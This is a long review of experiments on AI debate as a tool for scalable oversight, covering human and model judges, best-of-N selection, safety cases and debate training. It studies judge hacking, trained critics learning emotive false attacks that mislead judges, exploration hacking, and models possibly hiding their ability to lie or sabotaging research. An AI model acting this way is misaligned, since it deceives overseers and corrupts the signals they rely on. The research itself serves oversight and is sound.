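*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an experiment with judges who already had strong opinions. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half believed that people had made the virus and that vaccines or masks do not work. The judges rated specific claims as true or false before and after a debate or a consultancy.

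Before hearing any arguments, the sceptics were right about as often as the mainstream group. People with mainstream views can also get answers wrong. For example, one of the true claims was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, and someone who firmly believes in masks might reject it.

GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. It had reliable sources for the true version of each claim and misinformation for the false version, and judges couldn't open any of these sources. Each debate or consultancy lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The table shows the human judges' accuracy on COVID-19 claims across 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

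| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, adds human judgments of climate claims and reports that debate's advantage was 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

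On COVID-19, debate's accuracy lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the lead for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised both groups' accuracy by 7 points. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The difference between the leads could be due to chance, since a test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs gave p = 0.13.

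Unlike the consultants in the coding pilots, these consultants could mislead people. Judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges switched 60% of the time and sceptics 39%.

Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always stated 50% would score 0.25. Both groups scored about 0.27 before hearing any arguments. Scores improved to 0.231 after debates and worsened to 0.335 after consultancies.

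The order of the experiment may have favoured debate. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more experienced and may have been better at weighing arguments. Their starting accuracy was only about 2 points higher, so they did not know much more about the claims.

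### Unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 study by having each person judge only one session. They recruited about 690 people online for five experiments and kept the responses of 507. The questions covered 10 scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers, lab-grown embryo models and images of black holes. Most participants probably knew little about these topics, and the group's first answers were on average no better than guesses.

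Each topic had a true and a false general statement, plus 10 pairs of specific statements that followed from them. For example, the false general statement about supersonic aircraft was that nobody has managed to build one that flies reliably. Someone who believes this will probably also believe that the United States merely researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, rather than banning it. Participants first chose a general statement, which showed whether their broader belief was right, and then a specific one.

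Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, which had three rounds and up to 100 words per turn. The debaters had no hidden text to quote. In the debate about supersonic flight, one pointed out that Concorde carried passengers from 1976 and that an American ban had kept it off profitable routes. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with the general statement on its side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and differ only in wording.

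| | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debates was statistically significant (p = .028) after a correction for the number of tests. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised average confidence from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than debate produced.

The questions limit what this result can show. They are hard because the subject is unfamiliar, but they don't require long reasoning. One fact, such as Concorde's first commercial flight, can settle some of them. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them.

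### Was debate better than consultancy?

The tests behind these results compare each group with its own starting accuracy, not debate with consultancy. The debate group also started 10 points lower. People who start below 50% have more room to improve, and would gain something even by answering at random the second time. Comparing debate's gain of 16 points with consultancy's loss of 2.5 therefore overstates the benefit of debate. Comparing only the final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, doesn't account for the debate group's worse start, and the difference between those scores could easily be due to chance.

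In two of the other experiments, people read the same kind of debate and gave a second answer before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three groups, a total of 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of 10 points is a better estimate of debate's effect than the headline gain of 16 points, which was the largest of the three.

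The combined group also started close to the consultancy group. It finished 10 points ahead, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 2 points in favour of consultancy to 22 in favour of debate. So the study is good evidence that debate improves people's answers, but 80 consultancies are too few to establish that debate produces more right answers than consultancy.

### Who changed their minds

The published counts also show how often people moved in each direction. The table covers the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment and everyone in the technology experiments who was asked the same question before and after a debate or consultancy.

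| | Of those right at first, share who ended wrong | Of those wrong at first, share who ended right |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 13% | 43% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Technologies, debate | 16% | 35% |
| Technologies, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

In both experiments, consultancy corrected mistaken people about as often as debate did, but people who started with the right answer were far more likely to abandon it after a consultancy than after a debate. Consultants face no opponent, which makes it easier for them to correct a mistaken judge when they defend the right answer and to mislead a judge when they defend the wrong one. For sceptics in the COVID-19 experiment, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy.

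Debate had no clear advantage over consultancy for people who were confident and wrong. Of the COVID-19 judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, 33% corrected it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the technology experiments, people with low confidence seemed to gain slightly more from debate than confident people did, but this difference was not significant either.

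A mistaken belief about the whole topic was also hard to overcome. Across the three technology groups, 28% of people with a false general belief chose the right specific answer before the debate and 44% did afterwards. They improved more than people with a true general belief, who went from 65% to 70%, but they still scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. A supervisor who is mistaken about a subject may therefore remain an unreliable judge even after a good debate.

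### Does the correction carry over?

If a debate about the American ban convinces someone that supersonic airliners existed, it should also help that person answer other questions about those aircraft. Carro and colleagues tested this by asking 89 people about a different pair of statements after the debate. One pair concerned whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

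Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one, but the data do not establish that anything carried over (p = 1.0 after correction). The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 49% to 67%, which includes chance accuracy. The second question may also have been easier.

Carro and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that people scored almost the same on a related question as others did on the question debated. But the interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so the benefit of debate may have carried over completely or mostly disappeared.

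### Panels of judges

A supervisor could ask several people to judge each question. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting existing verdicts into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read a debate on the same question. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = .028).

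Most of this improvement came from the debates. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time, roughly these people's accuracy after a debate, will have a correct majority about 63% of the time, so voting added about four points to a single judge's score. Voting also magnifies a group's lean toward right or wrong answers, so panels started lower than individuals, which makes their gain look larger.

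Weighted voting had the highest score of all the methods tested on people, but it beat simple voting by only two groups out of 72. When most members of a panel had started with a false general belief, the panel was right only 41.7% of the time with simple voting and 44.4% with weighted voting. Khan and colleagues gained much more accuracy by combining six verdicts, partly because their individual judges were already right 88% of the time.

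Discussion did not help. In one experiment, groups of two to four people talked online for up to 10 minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points. In another, each person chatted with two language models that defended opposite answers, without being told they were talking to models. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

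### Model judges with and without opinions

The same debates had mixed effects on language-model judges. Carro and colleagues tested each model both as itself and with instructions that gave it a general belief about the topic. Half of these beliefs were true and half false, to imitate the human sample. An asterisk marks a significant change.

| Judge | As itself, before | As itself, after | Given a belief, before | Given a belief, after |
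|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Three small open-weight models also became less accurate when they judged as themselves. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate did not significantly help any of these models, even when the researchers gave them beliefs in other ways, such as by altering their internal activity.

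Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models could already answer many of the questions and the dishonest debater could only make their answers worse. The small models may also have been too weak to assess the arguments. The explanation fits Kenton and colleagues' mixed results for judges who saw the same material as the debaters. But Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap between debater and judge on its own, so they treat the explanation as tentative.

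Debates moved Claude Sonnet 4 judges further towards the beliefs in their instructions, whereas people with false general beliefs had moved towards the truth. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among copies given a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among copies given a false one. After consultancies, both groups moved away from their assigned beliefs, as if they were deferring to the consultant. GPT-5.2 also became less accurate after debates when it had a false belief, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

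The instructions may partly explain why a model stuck to its false belief. The judge was instructed to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that didn't change its mind may have been playing the role it was given rather than failing to follow the argument.

Panels of models gained little. The researchers built the panels so that two of three judges, or four of seven, shared the same belief. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting did not raise accuracy significantly, and making the panel agree on an answer lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, whichever side was right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Those judges also had different demographic profiles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of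 mixing models from the effect of mixing profiles.

### Can models stand in for people?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many debate experiments use models instead. The COVID-19 study gave GPT-4o each participant's age, politics, other personal details and beliefs about the virus, to make it more like them. After debates, GPT-4o with these personas was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

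*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* presents this as a promising sign for automated supervision. But it also means that the personas made GPT-4o's accuracy less like that of the people it was imitating. It is unclear why giving the model people's beliefs, including the sceptics' false ones, improved its verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' study, giving models false beliefs sharply lowered their accuracy, perhaps because those beliefs bore directly on the questions.

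Matching people's accuracy is not enough, because a model judge can have the same score and make different mistakes. When GPT-4o judged the debates that people had judged, it agreed with them 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, because both will be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. For GPT-4o with a persona, the corresponding figure is about 61%, only about five points below its actual agreement with people, so knowing which debates misled the model would help little in predicting which ones misled people.

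After consultancies, personas did increase agreement, from 52.2% to 64.7%. An experiment comparing debate with consultancy could therefore reach different conclusions about people depending on how researchers set up the model judge.

*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found a similar problem outside oversight experiments when it compared how models and people rated more than 600 debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual human ratings in some respects, but their overall pattern of judgment differed substantially from that of people.

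Whether a model judge needs to match human judges depends on what it is for. If its verdicts will serve as the reward in training, it needs to be accurate, but it doesn't need to make the same mistakes as people. Experiments with that model then test the actual supervisor. If the aim is to learn how debate would affect human supervisors, results from a model judge can mislead in either direction. On the technology questions, for example, debate helped people but not Claude Sonnet 4. On COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o with personas reached 78% accuracy, while people reached 70%.

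Researchers could still use models to narrow a long list of debate formats before testing the best ones on people. They would also need to test some of the rejected formats on people, because a format that fails with a model that already knows the answers may work for a person who doesn't.

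## Why can untrained debates not settle what training would do?

In almost all the experiments described so far, the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Training would change how debaters argue, which answers they give and which of the judge's weaknesses they exploit. Researchers can imitate part of this effect by sampling many arguments and keeping the ones the judge prefers. In the most detailed such test, a critic made it harder for a model to exploit a weak judge, but selecting more persuasive critiques had no detectable benefit.

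### Before and after learning to win

The 2018 theory describes debaters at equilibrium, but a prompted debater has not searched for a winning strategy. If its argument loses, it will argue the same way in the next debate, because the verdict doesn't change its weights.

Prompted debates can show whether the first rewards in training would favour right answers, but not what further training would produce, because every update to one debater changes what the other has to argue against.

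### Reluctant liars

Most of the debaters were chat models whose developers had trained them to be honest, which may have made them bad at lying. Poor lies make judges look more accurate after both debates and consultancies, so this handicap could make debate's lead over consultancy look either too large or too small. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models.

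A transcript also can't show why a lie was unconvincing, because a model that can't lie well and a model that is hiding its ability to do so may write the same weak argument.

### The judge's accuracy and the model's

Most experiments measure how often the judge is right, but training is meant to make the model's own answers right, and either can improve without the other.

Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 solutions right, and a judge accepts 40% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct about 28 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, or 52 in all, barely better than chance. Its verdicts are still useful as rewards, because a right solution is twice as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. Arcadia Alignment makes this point in its 2026 study, noting that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

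Training can also expose flaws in a judge that looked accurate on untrained debates. Suppose a judge evaluates 95% of solutions correctly but accepts any solution that includes a claim that an expert has already checked it. A prompted model never writes this claim, so the judge looks excellent. If the model learns to write it during training, it can earn its reward without solving the problem. Winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

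Elasky and colleagues warn that more accurate labels don't guarantee a better or more robust model after training. They also say speeches that change no verdicts might still be useful in training, for example by giving the model more varied arguments to learn from. Their experiments could not detect such an effect.

### Assigned and chosen answers

If researchers assign the answers, training on the verdicts can teach a debater to argue better, but not to choose a different answer. Training can improve the answers directly only if the model chooses them, as in the 2018 proposal or in proposer-critic debate.

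Letting debaters choose their answers also creates a risk that does not show up when answers are assigned. Suppose a judge prefers familiar answers. If a coin toss assigns the answers, each debater defends the familiar one half the time, so the bias makes the judge less accurate without favouring either debater. If debaters choose, both may learn to give the familiar answer, and then nobody argues against it. In debate theory, one of them could win by defending the truth instead, but this requires a judge who is willing to be convinced. In the experiments on moral dilemmas by Carro and colleagues, models moved towards the judge's apparent views even without training.

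### Tricks that work on every question

Suppose one argument in 1,000 contains a phrase that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 90%, whatever the question. A researcher who samples 16 drafts has only a 1.6% chance of getting one that contains the phrase, and could read hundreds of debates without noticing it.

Training can make a rare winning argument common. In a simple model of training, each update changes how often a kind of argument appears in proportion to how often it wins. The odds of seeing the phrase then grow by a factor of 1.8 with each update, and after 12 updates it appears in most arguments, provided the opponent and the judge don't adapt. Real training is less regular, but it also carries what works on one question over to the next, whereas sampling starts afresh each time.

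Training can make useful habits more common in the same way. A critic might learn to test every program on the smallest possible input, which critics that are only prompted do occasionally. Sampling debates from untrained models can therefore miss both the worst and the best effects of training.

### Best-of-N as a partial substitute

Best-of-N sampling shifts a model's output towards whatever the judge prefers. Suppose a researcher has a pool of N arguments, ranked by the judge's score from 1 (worst) to N (best). If one draws n arguments at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the best, the argument with rank r is kept with probability

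(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second subtracts the chance that every draw ranks below r. In a pool of 50, the top argument has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. A researcher can calculate the effect of stronger selection without generating any new text.

Khan et al. and Kenton et al. used best-of-N to make debaters more persuasive, then measured the judge's accuracy. Arcadia Alignment used it to select the proposer's solutions and measured how many of those were correct, which is closer to the aim of training. Arcadia Alignment also applied best-of-N to critiques and rebuttals separately, to find out which part of the debate caused any improvement.

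### Surviving the worst critique

For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produces a tree in which every path from a solution to a rebuttal is a complete debate. The judge answers "yes" or "no" when asked if the solution is correct, and its score is the probability it gives to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

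An invented tree shows how the selection works. It has three solutions, each with three critiques, and no rebuttals. The numbers are the judge's scores.

| Solution | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average of the three | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| B (right) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
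| C (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the proposer does best by offering A. An ordinary critic picks a critique at random, so the proposer's result depends on the average critique, and A is still the best choice. A critic that always finds the most damaging critique lowers A to 0.30, and the proposer then does best with B, which holds up better against its worst critique.

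B also wins under weaker selection. If the critic draws two critiques and uses the more damaging one, A's expected score is 0.53 and B's is 0.58. With rebuttals, the proposer also selects the reply that best restores the judge's confidence, so the critic has to anticipate that reply when it chooses its attack.

The full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model, which cost around $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each additional speech multiplies the number of calls, so longer debates soon become too expensive.

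### What 28 questions showed

The main experiments used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in more than 5% but no more than 60% of eight attempts, so that selection could improve the results. Sonnet 4.6 was the main debater and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model, the main judge. Further tests used GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12B as judges.

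Without a critic, the outcome depended on the task. On ARC-AGI puzzles, selecting solutions the judge liked raised the proposer's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On the ten programming questions, the selected solutions won more often but were right less often, as one would expect from judge hacking.

Adding a critic removed this effect on programming, where the proposer won less often and was right more often. It also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. The researchers had told the critic to attack every solution and never concede, so the judge couldn't learn anything from the fact that the critic objected, and the content of the critiques must have made the difference. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics could agree with the proposer, so an objection could itself inform the judge.

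The extra text does not fully explain the improvement either. When the researchers let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate, its solutions improved, but debate still did better on programming and puzzles. On Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate. The general pattern also held on 30 other questions picked at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 got right only some of the time.

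### Did a stronger critic help?

Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three tasks. Arcadia Alignment considers this result inconclusive. Stronger selection leaves fewer critiques to base the estimates on, which makes them noisier, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Also, a stronger critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one, and ten or twenty samples may be too few to reach that point.

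A follow-up comment on the study separates two uses of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques gives a steadier estimate of how well a solution withstands criticism, and had a large effect. Picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging over several critiques rather than from a contest between two skilled opponents.

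The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger selection helped because the better critiques more often contained a specific input on which the program failed. One problem was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with N branches of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single worked example. A weak critique gave the answer for two branches of length 1 as 6, which matched the formula, and the judge scored the solution 0.59. A stronger critique gave 4 for the same tree, and the score fell to zero.

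The correct value is 5. The formula was wrong, but the judge rejected it because of a false calculation. Selection favoured this critique because it convinced the judge, and the same kind of confident error could also lead the judge to reject a correct solution. On another question, where selection made the results worse, even the strongest critique showed that the program's method worked on the two specific inputs it tested.

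### How close is selection to training?

Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-N is worth taking seriously as a substitute for training. Selection raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points, far more than a single training update would, and was strong enough to cause judge hacking. The researchers also cite a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that best-of-N and reinforcement learning follow similar curves as they optimize harder against a reward model, although reinforcement learning goes further. They caution that this comparison is less straightforward with two players.

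The researchers' main reservation is that best-of-N can't show whether a trick learned on one question spreads to others. A practical limit is that the judge gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, although letting the Qwen judge reason on the programming questions changed little. The debaters could not reason privately either, and critics often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust the critics. The researchers also did not test how much the results depend on the debaters' instructions.

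They describe success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. It does seem insufficient, since a universal trick could appear later. It is less clear that success under selection is necessary. If critics need practice before they can reliably find counterexamples, training could produce a benefit that selecting from today's critiques would not reveal.

### What judges can contribute to a safety case

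A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. They argue in four steps:

1. Debate training has reached an approximate equilibrium.
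2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the company uses the agent.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Experiments with judges are relevant mainly to one premise of the second step, that human verdicts are reliable enough. Random mistakes matter little because they average out during training, but the agent would learn to exploit systematic ones, such as a weakness for emotional appeals. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing this premise with trial debates, comparing the verdicts with known answers where possible. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they don't know what level of systematic error would be low enough.

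Even here, the existing experiments fit imperfectly. In the sketch, the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small claim and the judge rules only on that, whereas in most experiments the judge reads the whole exchange and answers the original question. The agent's research tasks would each take a person 5 to 15 days, far longer than answering a question about a short story. A model would also have to imitate the human judges faithfully during training. GPT-4o agreed only modestly with people on COVID-19 debates, which is a reason for caution, though Buhl and colleagues worry more about a model that deliberately misrepresents human judgment.

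The table lists premises for which judge experiments provide little or no evidence.

| Premise | Evidence the argument needs |
|---|---|
| Training can reach an equilibrium and has done so | Theory about training, and signs that further training brings little improvement |
| The debaters have not avoided arguments that would win | A guarantee about exploration, which nobody yet knows how to provide |
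| Obfuscated arguments do not win | A proof about the debate protocol |
| Small errors in individual judgments do not change the conclusion | Evidence that the relevant questions have stable arguments |

Exploration is a problem even if the judge is perfect, because training can reinforce an argument only if the model tries it. A model might deliberately preserve its behaviour by never using a counterargument that would expose its own errors, a strategy called exploration hacking. Its win rate could then level off as if training had reached an equilibrium. As one check, Buhl and colleagues propose taking many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the trained model should have been able to find. Best-of-N sampling would then help to monitor training as well as imitate it.

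Judge experiments can't rule out obfuscated arguments either. Even if judges do well with prompted debaters, those debaters may not have looked for such arguments. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

### Predictions for training

The experiments without training still suggest what training should do. Some of the researchers made these predictions themselves, and others follow from extending their results:

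1. *Judges become more accurate as debaters learn to win.* Khan and colleagues expect this from their tournament, and Michael and colleagues from the mistakes in their human debates. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest a smaller effect when the judge sees the same evidence as the debaters.
2. *Judges become less accurate as a single adviser learns to persuade them.* Khan and colleagues saw this when they selected more persuasive consultants.
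3. *A model that trains against a weak judge alone eventually wins more often but answers less accurately.* Arcadia Alignment saw this on programming questions.
4. *A critic delays or prevents this decline.* The evidence again comes from Arcadia Alignment.
5. *An untrained critic works about as well as one that trains alongside the proposer.* This extends the same study's inconclusive result about stronger critics.
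6. *Debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions.* Elasky and colleagues found this pattern in verdicts on prompted debates and make no claim about training.
7. *Rebuttals make little difference.* Elasky and colleagues' verdicts point this way, but Arcadia Alignment's results varied with the task.
8. *Models that choose their own answers drift towards what the judge wants to hear.* Carro and colleagues' moral dilemmas suggest this.

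The fifth prediction conflicts most directly with the 2018 proposal, which relies on both sides improving together. If a fixed critic is enough, much of the benefit comes from having a second opinion, and developers could avoid the difficulty of training two opponents at once. The first prediction could be wrong even if debate works, because a judge can become less accurate while the model's answers improve, so a training experiment has to measure both the judge's accuracy and the quality of the answers.

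## What happened when debaters were trained?

Only a few studies have trained debaters, and their results are mixed. Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, used stories hidden from the judge and assigned debaters the answers they defended. In one, training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. In 2026, two teams trained models that wrote their own solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate when the models trained with a critic than when they trained against a weak judge alone. But the critics also learned to mislead the judge, and one team had to limit the length of critiques to control this.

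### A debater and a judge trained together

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes an early attempt at Anthropic to train debaters. The debaters were versions of Claude 2, and they argued over two-choice QuALITY questions about a hidden story. Each side wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because models in the company's earlier work had struggled to engage with their opponents over several rounds.

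A single model wrote the arguments for both answers. The judge scored each answer, and the reward for each argument was its answer's score minus the other answer's score. If the scores were 2 and 0.5, the rewards were 1.5 and −1.5. Training on these rewards made the debater win more often, and best-of-N sampling raised its win rate further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the debater was learning to find better evidence. But more persuasive debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

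Radhakrishnan also trained a judge alongside the debater, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 other questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same answers but shown no arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had become better at evaluating arguments. Each figure is an average over the same range of debaters, so the gain came from training the judge, not the debater. This method needs known answers to similar questions, which a supervisor may not have.

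### Learning to win against a fixed judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they fine-tuned before the experiment on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Without this fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo sided with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers.

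The debater first learned to imitate transcripts from the same two studies. It then trained on its own debates with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two responses:

1. Two copies of the model hold a two-turn debate. On each turn, one side writes two versions of its speech, and the debate continues separately from each version. This produces four complete debates.
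2. The judge reads each of the four and states its confidence in that side's answer.
3. A second-turn speech receives the judge's confidence in the one debate that contains it. A first-turn speech receives the average of two.
4. The model learns to prefer the version with the higher score.

Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that one response was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If C₁ and C₂ are the scores of the two speeches, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

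1 / (1 + e^(−7(C₁ − C₂)))

The target is about 80% for scores of 70% and 50%, but only about 53% for scores of 52% and 50%, so small differences in the judge's confidence have little effect on training.

The trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of their debates. On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate when the trained model debated a copy of itself than when the starting model did (p < 10⁻⁶). The gain appeared both on questions that the starting model could answer and on those it got wrong. The judge had never trained on the trained model's arguments, and the debaters' rewards did not depend on which answer was right.

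Training consultants had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy, but it raised the share of sessions in which the judge sided with them from 36% to 50%. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while the trained consultants quoted about 70% fewer. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from their first speeches.

Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. It ranked the debaters at different stages of training almost exactly as the original judge had, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51. Without an opponent, consultants seem to have learned partly what persuaded the original judge in particular.

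### Most of the lead came from hearing both sides

The researchers compared debate with three kinds of consultancy. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over models from different stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, rated separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
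| Debate | A case for each answer, with replies | 77% |

Seven points of debate's nine-point advantage over single consultancy therefore came from giving the judge a case for each answer and letting it compare them. The other two points could come from the replies or from a difference in training. The experts in double consultancy had trained as single consultants, and their arguments had become repetitive, whereas debaters had trained against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues think the difference in training is the more likely cause, because one-turn debates, which contain no replies, were as useful to the judge as two-turn debates.

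### A critic that rejected correct solutions

In both early studies, the researchers assigned the answers, so training could improve the arguments but not the answers. In 2026, Wells and colleagues let a proposer write its own solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Copies of Qwen3-30B served as proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. For comparison, the team trained one proposer without a critic and another on the known answers.

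Solutions to new problems became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the known answers, as the researchers had expected. But in the longer debates, where the critic spoke twice, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to use harsh, emotive language to call every solution incomplete or wrong, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Sometimes the critic first agreed with a solution and then attacked it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

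The proposer can still improve with such a judge because training compares several attempts at the same problem, so right solutions only have to earn the reward more often than wrong ones.

Wells and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-30B as the judge. This judge was nearly perfect from the start, and the runs with and without a critic improved by similar amounts. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions. The critic again learned to make false attacks, but more slowly.

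The results come from a single random seed, so another run might rank the methods differently. The team also put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for training without a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also points out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems and that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to work within that limit.

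### A larger test at Google DeepMind

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, reports a larger experiment by a Google DeepMind team that included several co-authors of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study. The team trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below this level but soon passed it.

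In the main version of the debate, each round of training works as follows:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, and r is the share of verdicts in the proposer's favour.
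4. The proposer earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Both rewards update the same model. The researchers used the known answers only to measure progress, except in a separate run that rewarded right answers directly and served as an upper baseline. In a post about the study, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they explain that after training they would keep only the proposer's first solution. The critic therefore doesn't have to be honest, as long as its attacks lead the proposer to write better solutions.

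### What the proposer learned without a critic

When the proposer trained against the judge alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Arcadia Alignment had seen the same pattern on programming questions when it selected the solutions a weak judge preferred.

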